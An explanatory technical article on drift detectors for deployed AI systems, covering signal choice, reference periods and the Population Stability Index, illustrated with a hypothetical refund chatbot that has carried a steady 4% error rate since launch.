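# Drift detectors calibrated on past behaviour, and the flaws they accept as normal

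## What a drift detector compares, and with what

A drift detector is a program that compares what a deployed AI system is doing now with a record of what it did before, and raises an alert when the difference passes a limit. Banks use drift detectors on credit models, payment companies use them on fraud filters, and firms with customer chatbots use them too. Drift here means a change over time in the distribution of a system's inputs, outputs or measured quality. For example, customers may start asking about different things, replies may get shorter, or a larger share of replies may be wrong.

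Drift detection is part of monitoring AI systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that measurement has to go on once real users arrive, because most testing before release happens in controlled conditions and a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. The report divides monitoring into six categories. Drift detectors serve mainly functionality monitoring, which the report sums up in the question "Does the system continue to work as intended?" The word "continue" presupposes that the system worked as intended at the start.

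### The refund assistant

The example used throughout is invented. A retailer runs a customer-service chatbot, built on a language model, that sends 100,000 replies a day. Since launch, 4% of its replies, or 4,000 a day, have misstated the refund policy, for example by promising refunds on sale goods, which the policy excludes.

Each day the retailer draws a graded sample, which is a random batch of 500 replies that people judge right or wrong. On an average day, 20 of the 500 (4%) are wrong. The owner of the service would tolerate 0.5%, or two to three wrong replies per sample, so the actual error rate is eight times the tolerable one. The 0.5% is an acceptance limit, meaning that it is based on what users or the owner can tolerate, regardless of how the system behaved in the past. These figures are hypothetical, and for simplicity we assume that the graders make no mistakes and that the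 assistant makes no other kind of error.

### The parts of a monitor

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, most of them from industry, and sorts monitoring techniques by stage. People first define the monitor. Software then observes the system, detects a difference and notifies someone. Analysis and a response follow. A drift detector covers the stages from definition to notification and has six parts: a signal, a reference period, a current window, a drift statistic, an alert threshold and the alert itself.

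The signal is a quantity that software logs while the system is in use. The retailer could log the topic of every question, the length of every reply, or how often customers ask for a person. Collecting these takes almost no extra work. The verdicts on the graded sample are also a signal, but they take more work because people have to read the replies.

The reference period is the stretch of past data that the monitor treats as normal and compares everything else with. The retailer might pick the first four weeks after launch. NannyML's *Data requirements*, a guide to an open-source monitoring library, states that performance over the chosen period is "assumed to be stable and acceptable". For a model that has just gone live, NannyML also accepts the test set, the examples that the developers held back for evaluation.

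The detector compares the reference period with the current window, a recent batch of data such as yesterday's or last week's replies. A drift statistic measures how far the two differ as a single number. Subtraction is enough for a simple signal. If 10% of questions concerned refunds in the first four weeks and 18% did last week, the difference is 8 percentage points. Signals with many possible values require a more elaborate statistic, commonly the Population Stability Index (PSI). For each bin of values, PSI multiplies the difference between the two batches' shares by the logarithm of their ratio, then sums the results.

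The alert threshold is the value beyond which the monitor raises an alert. If the retailer has set it at 5 points, a difference of 8 triggers an alert, perhaps as an e-mail to an engineer or a red mark on a dashboard. People do most of the work after that. Naveed and colleagues found plenty of automation for detecting and reporting a difference, but much less for finding its cause or correcting it.

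They also point out that the same metric can lead to different conclusions under different baselines and thresholds. If the retailer had taken its reference period from the weeks after Christmas, when refund questions made up, say, 17% of the traffic, last week's 18% would have differed by one percentage point and triggered no alert, even though the questions and replies were the same.

### Why teams watch for change

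The retailer wants to know how many replies are wrong, but change is easier to measure, and for many systems it is the only thing anyone can measure in time.

Banks faced this problem long before chatbots existed. A credit scorecard is a statistical model that gives an applicant points for attributes such as income and converts the total into a probability of default. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that a bank that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted probability of 5% has to wait twelve months to learn whether about five of them default. In the meantime, it can check whether its present customers resemble those whose records were used to build the scorecard. Yurdakul's doctoral thesis, *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018), lists changes in the economy, business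 strategy, company policy and regulation as reasons they might not. A high population stability index (PSI) can then lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the Federal Reserve.

The FDIC (2024), which insures US bank deposits, publishes a manual for its examiners. A chapter dated March 2007 describes the PSI as a comparison with the "original development sample", which consists largely of old accounts whose outcomes the bank already knows. The manual gives the usual minimum as 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, whose outcomes the modellers must infer. Someone independent of the modellers tests the scorecard before the bank uses it. So when new applicants resemble the sample, they resemble people on whom the bank has compared the scorecard with real outcomes. A detector that uses the first month of live traffic as its reference makes the same kind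 of comparison, but the model may not have been checked against real outcomes for that month.

Other fields wait as long as the banks do, or longer. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, a preprint by an independent researcher, calls the time between a decision and its known outcome the blind period. In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make. It lasts months to years for insurance claims, and years for some clinical predictions. Regulated firms also need time to approve a changed model, so six months or more can pass between first suspecting a fault and confirming it.

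*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measures how delays in learning the true outcomes affect drift alerts. In a simulated mental-health application with 300 cases a day, precision (the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. When the true outcomes arrived at once, a detector that compared precision with its earlier level raised an alert soon after the decline began. When outcomes arrived a week late, the alert lagged by several simulation steps of just under two days each. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental health, no alert came before the simulation ended.

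The retailer may never learn whether the refund assistant's replies were correct. A customer wrongly told that a sale item qualifies for a refund may never try to return it, or may try, be refused, and not connect the refusal to the chatbot. Unless somebody grades the replies, the retailer has little data beyond their topics, their lengths and the occasional complaint.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), an earlier literature review, separates detectors into two families. One tracks the error rate, which requires knowing the correct answers. The other tracks distributions and doesn't need those answers, but the shifts it flags may not affect performance.

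Most of the evidence suggests that change is a poor proxy for error. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), citing earlier work, describes the correlation between change in a model's inputs and actual loss of performance as weak. *Severe but Harmless* (2026), a study of forecasting models, cites similar results: measures of distance between datasets have given unreliable estimates of performance for image models, and scores from shift detectors have predicted performance poorly on tabular data. It also cites a stronger result, in which the size of a shift correlated with a forecasting model's loss at above 0.60 across datasets. A correlation of that strength makes a drift alert worth investigating, but it isn't enough to infer an error rate from a drift statistic. It also comes from comparing different datasets, whereas a monitor compares different weeks of one deployment.

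### Drift, acute regressions and launch flaws

It is easy to run together three things that call for different instruments: drift, an acute regression and a launch flaw.

Drift is the broadest of them, since it covers any change in the distribution of inputs, outputs or measured quality, for better or worse. In the refund example, the rise in refund questions from 10% to 18% is drift. If the assistant handles the additional questions as well as the earlier ones, the drift is harmless, and the engineer who answers the alert will find nothing to repair. In a banking example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank built its scorecard on 100,000 customers, half of them men. At review it has another 100,000, of whom 50.5% are men. Under the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard statistical test, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance is 0.15%, so the test rejects the hypothesis that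 nothing has changed. The change is real, but du Pisanie and colleagues expect most practitioners to agree that it does not matter. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) makes the general complaint that shift-detection methods are prone to false positives when a shift does not make the model worse.

An acute regression is a worsening that begins after the reference period. Suppose that in the seventh month an engineer edits the assistant's standing instructions, and the share of wrong replies rises from 4% to 9% overnight. The graded sample now contains about 45 wrong replies a day instead of about 20. Measured quality has changed, so this is also drift, and it is harmful. A detector that watches the graded sample is meant to catch it.

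A detector that watches only inputs and outputs may miss an acute regression. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring research, defines feature drift as a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs; prediction drift as a change in P(Ŷ), the distribution of the system's outputs; and concept drift as a change in P(Y | X), the relation between an input X and its right answer Y. Suppose the retailer shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30 without updating the assistant. Customers ask the same questions and get the same replies, so P(X) and P(Ŷ) don't change, but many of the replies are now wrong because P(Y | X) has changed. Grading would reveal this if the graders worked from the new policy, but topic counts and reply lengths would not.

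Solozobov tested this blind spot on a public dataset of about 590,000 transactions, with drift added artificially. A combination of monitors that didn't need true outcomes detected the drift in every trial where the inputs shifted, but in none where only the relation between inputs and fraud changed. The perfect detection rate is partly due to the artificial drift, which is cleaner than drift in live traffic. The failure is more general, because a monitor that uses only inputs can't detect a change that leaves the inputs the same.

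A launch flaw is a fault that the system already had when the team recorded its reference period. For example, the system has misstated the refund policy in 4% of its replies since the first four weeks, so comparing any later window with that period gives a difference near zero and raises no alert. Over a year, this adds up to 1.46 million wrong replies. A detector that measures only change can therefore miss a serious fault that stays steady and raise an alert over a large change that is harmless.

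Researchers usually exclude launch flaws by assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), for example, starts from conditions under which the model "is known to perform satisfactorily", and counts a shift as harmful only if it raises error too far above the level in those conditions. That definition is sound if someone has established that the model performed satisfactorily. Practical guidance can be looser. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* advises customers to build the baseline from initial production data, so that it captures actual operating performance, "which may vary from your release criteria thresholds". This makes sense for spotting later changes, which have to be compared with how the system really behaves. But a retailer whose system has a 4%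 error rate at launch would then record 4% as the baseline, even if its release criterion was 0.5%.

Whether a fault counts as a launch flaw or an acute regression depends on when the reference period falls. The bad edit in the seventh month is an acute regression for a monitor that uses the first four weeks as its reference period. If the retailer sets up a new monitor in the eighth month and uses the seventh as its reference period, the same 9% is a launch flaw.

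## Choosing the signal to watch and the reference period

Anyone who sets up a drift detector must choose a quantity to log and a period of past data to compare it with. These choices come before the choice of statistic or threshold, and they limit which faults the detector can report.

A drift detector can watch three kinds of signal: inputs (what users send), outputs (what the system returns) and measured quality (whether the output was judged right). These signals differ in cost, delay and the faults that can show up in them.

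| Signal | Cost | Available | Faults that could appear in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: topic mix, length, language | Almost nothing, since software already logs them | At once | New kinds of question, broken data feeds |
| Outputs: reply length, refusal rate, scores | Almost nothing, or a cheap classifier | At once | A swapped model, cut-off replies, sudden over-caution |
| Embeddings of questions or replies | One small model call per text | Within seconds | Changes of subject or style |
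| Automatic grader | At least one large model call per reply | Within minutes | Errors that the grader recognises |
| Graded sample | Staff time | A day or more | Errors that people recognise, if common enough to turn up in the sample |
| Complaints | Little | Days to weeks, or never | Errors that customers notice and report |

### Inputs

Suppose a customer of the retailer writes, "Can I return the jacket I bought in the sale?" The input log records a topic (refunds), a length (ten words) and a time. The right answer is no, but the log entry is the same if the assistant says yes. The input log for the whole day is likewise identical whether the assistant gets none, 4,000 or all of its replies wrong. Any statistic computed from that log has the same value in all three cases, so no choice of statistic or threshold can distinguish them.

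A detector that watches inputs could still pick up a problem indirectly through follow-up messages, such as a burst of customers asking "Are you sure?" But a customer who has just been told that a sale jacket is refundable has little reason to question it.

A similar gap appears in real conversations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companion chatbots, found that replies shifted over four weeks while the mix of emotional situations that users brought stayed stable. One category of reply fell by 6.2 percentage points in the raw data and by 6.3 points when the audit recalculated each week with the mix fixed at its first-week values, so changes in the mix explained none of the decline. A monitor that tracked only the mix would have raised no alert. Users might still have disclosed more within each situation, but the one such change that the audit could measure was small and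 would tend to raise the category's share.

A language-model system can also change in places other than user messages. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the model, the retrieval system that finds documents for it, its tools, the feedback loop with users, and the refusal policy.

Input monitoring is still common because it takes few resources and gives immediate results. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system in an application with hundreds of millions of users. It works on structured descriptions of the queries because strict compliance rules limit the use of the queries themselves. The descriptions carry some measurable information about user satisfaction, but correlating them with quality at runtime remains future work. Naveed and colleagues found that feature drift was among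 the properties their 94 sources monitored most often, while only two sources monitored concept drift, a change in what counts as a right answer.

### Outputs

Output signals are closer to the fault because the data include the wrong reply. Whether the error is visible depends on which property of the reply the team logs. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a catalogue of measurement failures in AI systems, proposes several indicators of drift in a language model, including the distribution of reply lengths and the similarity of replies to earlier ones. These two can miss the error, because "Yes, you can return sale items" is about as long as "No, you can't return sale items", and if the assistant has given the wrong answer since launch, today's wrong replies closely resemble the earlier ones.

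The refusal rate is the share of requests that the assistant declines. It can jump when a model provider tightens its safety rules, and refusals can drive users away. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measured this effect from existing chat logs, using nearly identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For about half of the models that the method could measure precisely, a refusal lowered the chance that the user continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The analysis cost about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. The refusal rate is therefore a useful signal for a retailer, but it does not detect errors in the answers the assistant does give, such as wrongly promising a refund.

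Some teams want to know whether the provider has changed the model behind their system. One signal they can watch is the probability the model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), since some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested this by sending the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. Sudden shifts in the log probabilities pointed to 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly tracking of one endpoint would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeatedly running a test of 100 algebra questions.

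Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that needs only the output text and costs one-thirtieth as much as the next best method with the same limited access. Either technique could warn the retailer that something behind the assistant has changed. Neither shows whether the change made the refund answers better or worse, and Chauvin and colleagues point out that theirs can't distinguish a new model from a change in software or hardware. Two providers they asked about suspected changes declined to give details.

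A common signal for free text is the embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A team can average the embeddings of last week's replies and measure how far the average has moved. This can detect a change of subject, but small factual differences may barely move the average. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested thirteen embedding models on 1,000 synthetic financial questions, each with two candidate answers that differed only in a number. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. The test concerns matching answers to questions, not drift, but it suggests that numbers have little effect on these embeddings. A reply that gives a refund period of 60 days may therefore have nearly the same embedding as one that gives 30.

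Agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, provide further signals. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes an index of 12 measures, including how often an agent uses each tool, in what order, and with what parameters, compared across successive time windows. If the refund assistant could issue refunds itself, the index would reflect a sudden rise in its use of the payment tool. But an agent that has never checked whether an item was on sale makes the same calls in the same order every week, so the index would rate it as stable.

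### Measured quality

Measured quality is the only signal that compares a reply with the right answer, but it also takes the most work to collect. If judging one reply takes a minute, one person needs a little over eight hours to judge the retailer's daily sample of 500.

Many teams use a second language model to grade replies. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) call this the de facto standard for monitoring, but say its cost grows in proportion to traffic, so teams grade only a small part of it. They tested a cheaper estimate based on entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They summarised each reply's entropy in a few statistics, trained a small classifier on graded replies to predict quality from those statistics, and averaged its predictions over a category of replies.

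When the classifier was trained on two of ten science and mathematics benchmarks, its estimates correlated with true accuracy on the other eight at 0.90 or more for eight of nine small models (3 to 20 billion parameters). On real user conversations, where the classifier had to predict an automatic grader's scores, the method worked for only four of the nine. The method has an advantage over a drift statistic, which measures how much replies have changed. It estimates how good they are, so a fault present at launch could in principle lower the estimate. That would depend on the model being less certain when it is wrong, and an assistant working from a mistaken policy document may be quite certain that sale goods are refundable.

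Complaints and other real outcomes take little effort to collect, but many never arrive. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 15 sources report trouble with missing outcomes, and one reason outcomes go missing is that corrective action can remove them. A bank that blocks a suspicious payment never learns whether it was fraudulent. A shop assistant who honours a refund that the chatbot wrongly promised prevents the complaint that would have exposed the error.

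Claims that an easily collected signal tracks quality need checking on the system being monitored. Of the 78 sources in the review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation and only nine report an evaluation in live production. Most of the unevaluated claims come from outside the academic literature, mainly the websites of monitoring tools.

### A test of drift signals in long conversations

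*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether signals that can be computed without knowing the right answers would warn of a fall in accuracy. In each 100-turn conversation, a model had to track something that changed, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, and answer one question per turn. A solver computed the right answers, so Şenol knew the true accuracy throughout. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B) each went through 30 conversations twice, once with the whole conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies, and once with only the new message and a correct summary of the current state.

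Given the full history, all three models answered about 60% of the questions correctly in turns 1 to 5, but only about 10% from turn 21 onwards. Harder questions didn't cause the drop. In conversations that stayed easy throughout, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% with the summary.

The signals barely reflected this collapse. Some of them require several replies to the same prompt, which Şenol collected in full only for GPT-4o-mini.

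| GPT-4o-mini, full history | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency (how often repeated replies reach the same answer) | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence (absence of contradictions between successive reasoning steps) | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability (similarity of wording between repeated replies) | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Stability rose while almost all the accuracy disappeared. Consistency fell slowly, and mostly after most of the accuracy was gone. Şenol's explanation is that a model that has adopted a wrong running total can keep reasoning from it coherently. An alert on falling stability would never have gone off. An alert on any change in stability might have, but an engineer can't tell from a rise in similarity whether the replies are right.

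The choice of reference period also caused problems. Şenol wanted to set the detectors' thresholds on conversations of constant difficulty, which were meant to represent normal operation, but accuracy collapsed in those too. For most configurations, no threshold on accuracy could keep false alarms down to 5%. Detectors using the other signals caught at most 11% of the deliberate changes in difficulty within 33 turns. A later version of the detector used turns 1 to 30 as its reference period, but with the full history, accuracy starts to collapse during those turns.

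The tasks were narrower than customer service, and the models are well behind today's best. Even the experiment's hardest questions were too easy for Gemma 4 31B, a stronger open model, so we shouldn't expect a collapse of this size in a current leading model. The weakness of the signals depends less on model size, because repeated replies that share a mistake agree with each other whichever model wrote them.

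### Training data and test sets as the reference

Once a team has chosen a signal, it needs reference data to compare it with. Before launch, it can use the training data or a held-out test set.

Training data is plentiful and usually comes with known outcomes. It is a natural reference for inputs because the comparison shows whether today's cases resemble those the model learned from. Banks make a similar comparison with the sample used to build a scorecard. *Population Stability Index (PSI) Metrics*, a guide from the monitoring vendor Arthur, gives training data as an example of a fixed reference and recommends a fixed reference for regulatory reporting and long-term stability.

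NannyML, by contrast, tells users not to use training data as the reference. Models tend to overfit, doing better on the examples they were trained on than on new ones, so a team that used it would expect an accuracy that the model can't reach in use. NannyML's *Why Relying on Training Data for ML Monitoring Can Trick You* illustrates this with a classifier for Californian housing data, estimating its performance on the same later data twice, once with the training data as the reference and once with the test data. The training data produced a sharp rise in alerts, most of them meaningless, while the test data produced fewer.

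The two vendors disagree less than it seems, because overfitting distorts a model's accuracy and confidence on its training data but doesn't change the distribution of the inputs. Training data can therefore serve as the reference for an input signal but still mislead for a quality signal. The retailer can't use training data for either, because it doesn't have the language model's training data, and most of that text would look nothing like customer questions anyway.

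A held-out test set avoids the overfitting problem, and somebody has already checked the model's answers against an answer key. A team that relies on it assumes that the test questions resemble what customers will ask, that the key is correct, and that the score was good enough for launch. If nobody at the retailer wrote a test question about sale goods, the assistant could get a perfect score and still give 4,000 wrong replies on its first day. Test questions written by staff may also differ from real ones in length and wording, which would trigger drift alerts from the first morning and give the team a reason to switch to live traffic.

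### Live traffic, fixed or rolling

The first weeks of live traffic are a realistic reference because they capture customers' own wording and the behaviour of the complete system, with its standing instructions, documents and tools. But a team that uses them assumes that those weeks were typical and that the system was working properly.

NannyML's guide assumes that performance in the reference period is "stable and acceptable", and asks users to validate the ranges and distributions of the reference data. According to NannyML's *Data Preparation*, this data establishes "a pattern of acceptable behavior" and usually comes from the test set or from recent production data in which the model performed as expected. The user has to verify that the data meets these conditions. NannyML needs correct answers for the reference period to estimate or calculate performance, but not to detect drift in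 the inputs. A team can therefore load four weeks of ungraded traffic and get a working drift detector without anyone checking whether the system performed well in those weeks.

A signal can also be stable without being acceptable. The retailer's error rate was stable at 4% from the start, but that rate was never acceptable to the owner. A chart of past values can show that a signal was stable, but to find out whether the system was acceptable, the retailer needs verdicts on a sample of replies and a limit to compare them with.

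The alternative to a fixed period is a rolling one. Arthur documents a version that compares each new batch of data with the previous 30 days. The guide recommends this for day-to-day monitoring where the population changes with the seasons or the product, and advises teams to run it alongside a fixed reference. Chauvin and colleagues used a much shorter rolling reference for their log probabilities, comparing each run of 24 hourly samples with the previous 24.

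A rolling window updates the reference period but still defines normal by past behaviour. On day 200, the retailer's detector would compare that day's replies with those of days 170 to 199 and find about 4% wrong in both. It can also miss a slow decline. If the error rate climbed evenly from 4% to 9% over a year, each day's rate would exceed the average of the previous 30 days by only about 0.2 percentage points, or one extra wrong reply in a sample of 500. After a sudden jump to 9%, the difference would shrink as the window filled with bad days and disappear after 30 days, even if the fault remained. With a fixed reference from the launch weeks, the 5-point rise would stay visible in both cases, but the detector would still treat the original 4% error rate as normal.

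## Computing the Population Stability Index and judging its value

Once a team has chosen a signal and a reference period, it can compute the Population Stability Index (PSI) with a few lines of arithmetic. Deciding which values should trigger an alert is harder, because a PSI of 0.15 can arise by chance in a batch of 100 replies but is strong evidence of change in a batch of 10,000.

### The formula

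To compute PSI, a program sorts the reference data and the current data into the same bins, such as question topics or ranges of reply length. If qᵢ is the share of the reference data in bin i, and pᵢ is the share of the current data in that bin, then

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up over all bins. If a bin's share has grown, both factors are positive. If it has shrunk, both are negative. Every term is therefore zero or more, so a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another.

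Suppose the retailer sorts customers' questions into four topics, and the share about refunds rises from 10% to 18%, as in the earlier example.

| Topic | Reference | Last week | Difference | ln(ratio) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 10% | 18% | +0.08 | +0.588 | 0.0470 |
| Delivery | 40% | 36% | −0.04 | −0.105 | 0.0042 |
| Products | 30% | 28% | −0.02 | −0.069 | 0.0014 |
| Accounts | 20% | 18% | −0.02 | −0.105 | 0.0021 |
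| PSI | | | | | 0.0547 |

Refund questions contribute 0.047 of the total PSI of 0.055. A threshold of 5 percentage points on the refund share would have triggered an alert, but the usual lower PSI cut-off of 0.10 would not have.

The formula comes from information theory. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, averages the logarithm of their ratio, weighted by the shares of one distribution. The result depends on which distribution's shares are used. In the example, it is 0.030 with last week's shares and 0.025 with the reference shares. PSI is the sum of the two, which *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* identifies as the Jeffreys divergence.

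Swapping the two batches doesn't change the PSI, because it sums the divergence in both directions. A fall in wrong replies from 8% to 4% gives the same PSI as a rise from 4% to 8%, so an engineer who sees only the index can't tell an improvement from a decline in quality.

### Choosing the bins

Topics can serve directly as bins, but a continuous signal such as reply length needs cut points. *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a documentation page for the statistics software Minitab, describes a typical procedure. The program sorts the reference data and puts about 10% of it in each bin, keeping tied values together. If the last bin is less than half full, the program merges it with the one before. It then counts the current data in each bin.

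Bins that each hold an equal share of the data are safer than bins of equal width. A few very long replies would stretch the range and leave the upper equal-width bins almost empty. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, warn against equal-width bins for default probabilities, which are skewed in the same way.

The number of bins affects the PSI, but many people choose 10 or 20 without much justification, according to *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator*. If the retailer combined refunds and accounts into one topic, the PSI for the same week would drop from 0.055 to 0.017, because the decline in account questions would offset part of the growth in refund questions. Very fine bins cause the opposite problem, because each holds few cases and its share varies a lot by chance. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend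 at least five expected cases per bin in both batches, and ten where the distribution is skewed.

PSI also ignores the order of the bins. With ten bins for reply length, each holding 10% of the baseline replies, PSI is the same whether 5% of replies move from the shortest bin to the next shortest or to the longest.

### When a bin is empty

PSI becomes infinite if a bin contains data in one batch but not in the other, because the ratio is then zero or requires dividing by zero. In simulated credit data, du Pisanie and colleagues encountered this even though they had left the distribution of customers' outstanding balances unchanged. A few customers at review fell into a top bin that had been empty at development.

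*Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* reports an experiment in which software chose the bins automatically for 1,800 comparisons between random samples. Only four comparisons gave a finite PSI. This is an extreme case, because many of the samples were small or came from very different distributions, but it shows how easily fine bins can prevent the raw formula from giving a finite value.

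Practitioners adjust the formula to handle empty bins. Fiddler AI's *Measuring Data Drift with the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a monitoring vendor's guide, suggests adding 0.01 to every share or adding one case to every bin. The unstable population indicator instead adds one divided by the total number of cases in both batches to the shares inside the logarithm.

The choice matters most for rare faults. Suppose a kind of error never appeared among 14,000 graded replies in the reference period, then appears in 5 of 500 later replies. The raw PSI is infinite. Adding 0.01 to each share gives 0.007, the indicator gives 0.050, and adding one case to each bin gives 0.061. The PSI stays below 0.10 under all three patches, even though the fault is entirely new.

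Karasan and Hekimoğlu discuss a related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which needs no adjustment when a bin is empty in only one batch. It compares each batch with the average of the two, which is above zero for that bin, so the result stays finite.

### A rare fault barely moves the index

The retailer's graded sample has only two bins, wrong replies and right replies. Wrong replies rose from 4% in the reference period to 8% in the current window, so their bin contributes 0.04 × ln(0.08/0.04) = 0.0277. The bin for right replies contributes −0.04 × ln(0.92/0.96) = 0.0017. The PSI is only 0.029, although the assistant now gives 4,000 more wrong replies a day.

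| Wrong replies in the current window | Wrong replies a day | PSI against a 4% reference |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4,000 | 0 |
| 8% | 8,000 | 0.029 |
| 9% | 9,000 | 0.043 |
| 12.3% | 12,300 | 0.10 |
| 18.7% | 18,700 | 0.25 |

The bad edit in the seventh month raised errors from 4% to 9%, which would not have been enough to bring PSI to the lower cut-off of 0.10. In a daily sample of 500 replies, 20 are normally wrong, and PSI passes 0.10 only when graders find at least 62 wrong.

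The formula multiplies each logarithm by the change in the bin's share, so PSI can stay low when a rare fault doubles, because its share changes by only a few points. By contrast, if errors doubled from 40% to 80%, PSI would be 0.72. A better reference period would not remove this weakness. If the assistant had launched at the owner's acceptance limit of 0.5% and then worsened to 4%, an eightfold increase, PSI would have been only 0.074.

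### Where 0.10 and 0.25 come from

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index and its cut-offs to a 1994 textbook on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis. In Lewis's example, a value below 0.10 calls for no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for further investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean that the bank has to rebuild its scorecard. Yurdakul objects that people use these cut-offs without knowing how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

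In a small portfolio, a change in one borrower's risk category can alter the response that PSI suggests. Potgieter and colleagues give an example from a South African financial firm, with 50 borrowers in five risk categories and ten expected in each. Counts of 3, 8, 12, 13 and 14 produce a PSI of 0.227, which calls for an investigation. If one borrower moves from the first category to the second, PSI rises to 0.310, which suggests a rebuild.

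They also simulated a million samples for each of several settings. With ten equal categories and no change in the population, PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of samples of 50 borrowers, 0.9% of samples of 100, and practically none of 200. A rule that ignores sample size therefore has a much higher false-alarm rate in a small portfolio than in a large one.

The cut-offs can be too lenient for large portfolios. In another example, 2,000 borrowers fall into ten categories with 200 expected in each, but the actual counts range from 160 to 260. The PSI is only 0.025, which counts as no change under Lewis's rule, even though random variation between two samples of 2,000 would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time.

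A second simulation by Potgieter and colleagues is weaker evidence for the same point. They introduced a real change with a true PSI of 0.10 and found that the PSI computed from samples of 500 almost never reached 0.25. But Lewis reserved 0.25 for larger changes, and most of these samples would have fallen in the band that calls for an investigation.

### How large PSI gets by chance

Two batches drawn from the same distribution still differ a little by luck, so PSI is rarely exactly zero. Yurdakul and Naranjo worked out its typical size in a 2020 paper. As Karasan and Hekimoğlu restate the result, if nothing has changed, then approximately

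PSI ~ (1/n + 1/m) × χ²(B − 1)

where n is the number of cases in the current window, m is the number in the reference period, and B is the number of bins. The symbol χ²(B − 1) stands for a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the sum of B − 1 squared, independent standard normal variables. It has B − 1 degrees of freedom, not B, because the shares add up to 100% and the last one follows from the others.

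The result relies on an approximation for small changes. When p is close to q, ln(p/q) is roughly (p − q)/q, so each term of PSI is roughly (p − q)²/q. Pearson's chi-square test, a standard way to compare counts with expected counts, uses the same terms multiplied by the sample size.

A team can use the formula to compute a critical value, which is the alert threshold that corresponds to a chosen false-alarm rate. A chi-square variable with nine degrees of freedom exceeds 16.92 only 5% of the time. With ten bins and a reference period of 10,000 cases, this gives:

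| Cases in the current window | Average PSI with no change | Critical value for 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 |
| 100,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0019 |

With 100 cases a day and a threshold of 0.10, the retailer would get a false alarm on more than a third of days. With 100,000 cases a day, the same threshold would be over 50 times the critical value.

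Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked the formula on 10,000 simulated pairs of samples with 500 cases each. The average PSI was 0.0183, compared with a theoretical value of 0.0180. They recommend the approximation when both samples have at least 400 cases.

In trials comparing samples from two normal distributions a quarter of a standard deviation apart, PSI with the critical value detected the shift 32% of the time with 200 cases in each sample and 96% of the time with 1,000. The true index for a shift of that size is about 0.06, so a threshold of 0.10 would miss it in most large samples.

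For the refund assistant, a threshold that accounts for sample size is much lower than the rule of thumb. With 14,000 graded replies in the four-week reference period, 500 in the daily sample, and two bins, the critical value is 0.008. Graders usually find 20 wrong replies a day, which gives a PSI of zero. PSI exceeds the critical value when they find 30 or more, compared with 62 under the rule of thumb. It also exceeds the critical value when they find 12 or fewer, because PSI treats improvement and deterioration alike.

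### Finding critical values by simulation

The chi-square formula is unreliable when bins are thin. du Pisanie and colleagues give a recipe that avoids it and works for almost any drift statistic:

1. Take the reference shares and the size of the current window, and draw that many random cases according to those shares.
2. Compute the drift statistic between the simulated cases and the reference shares.
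3. Repeat this many times, say 10,000, and sort the results.
4. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, use the 9,500th value as the threshold.

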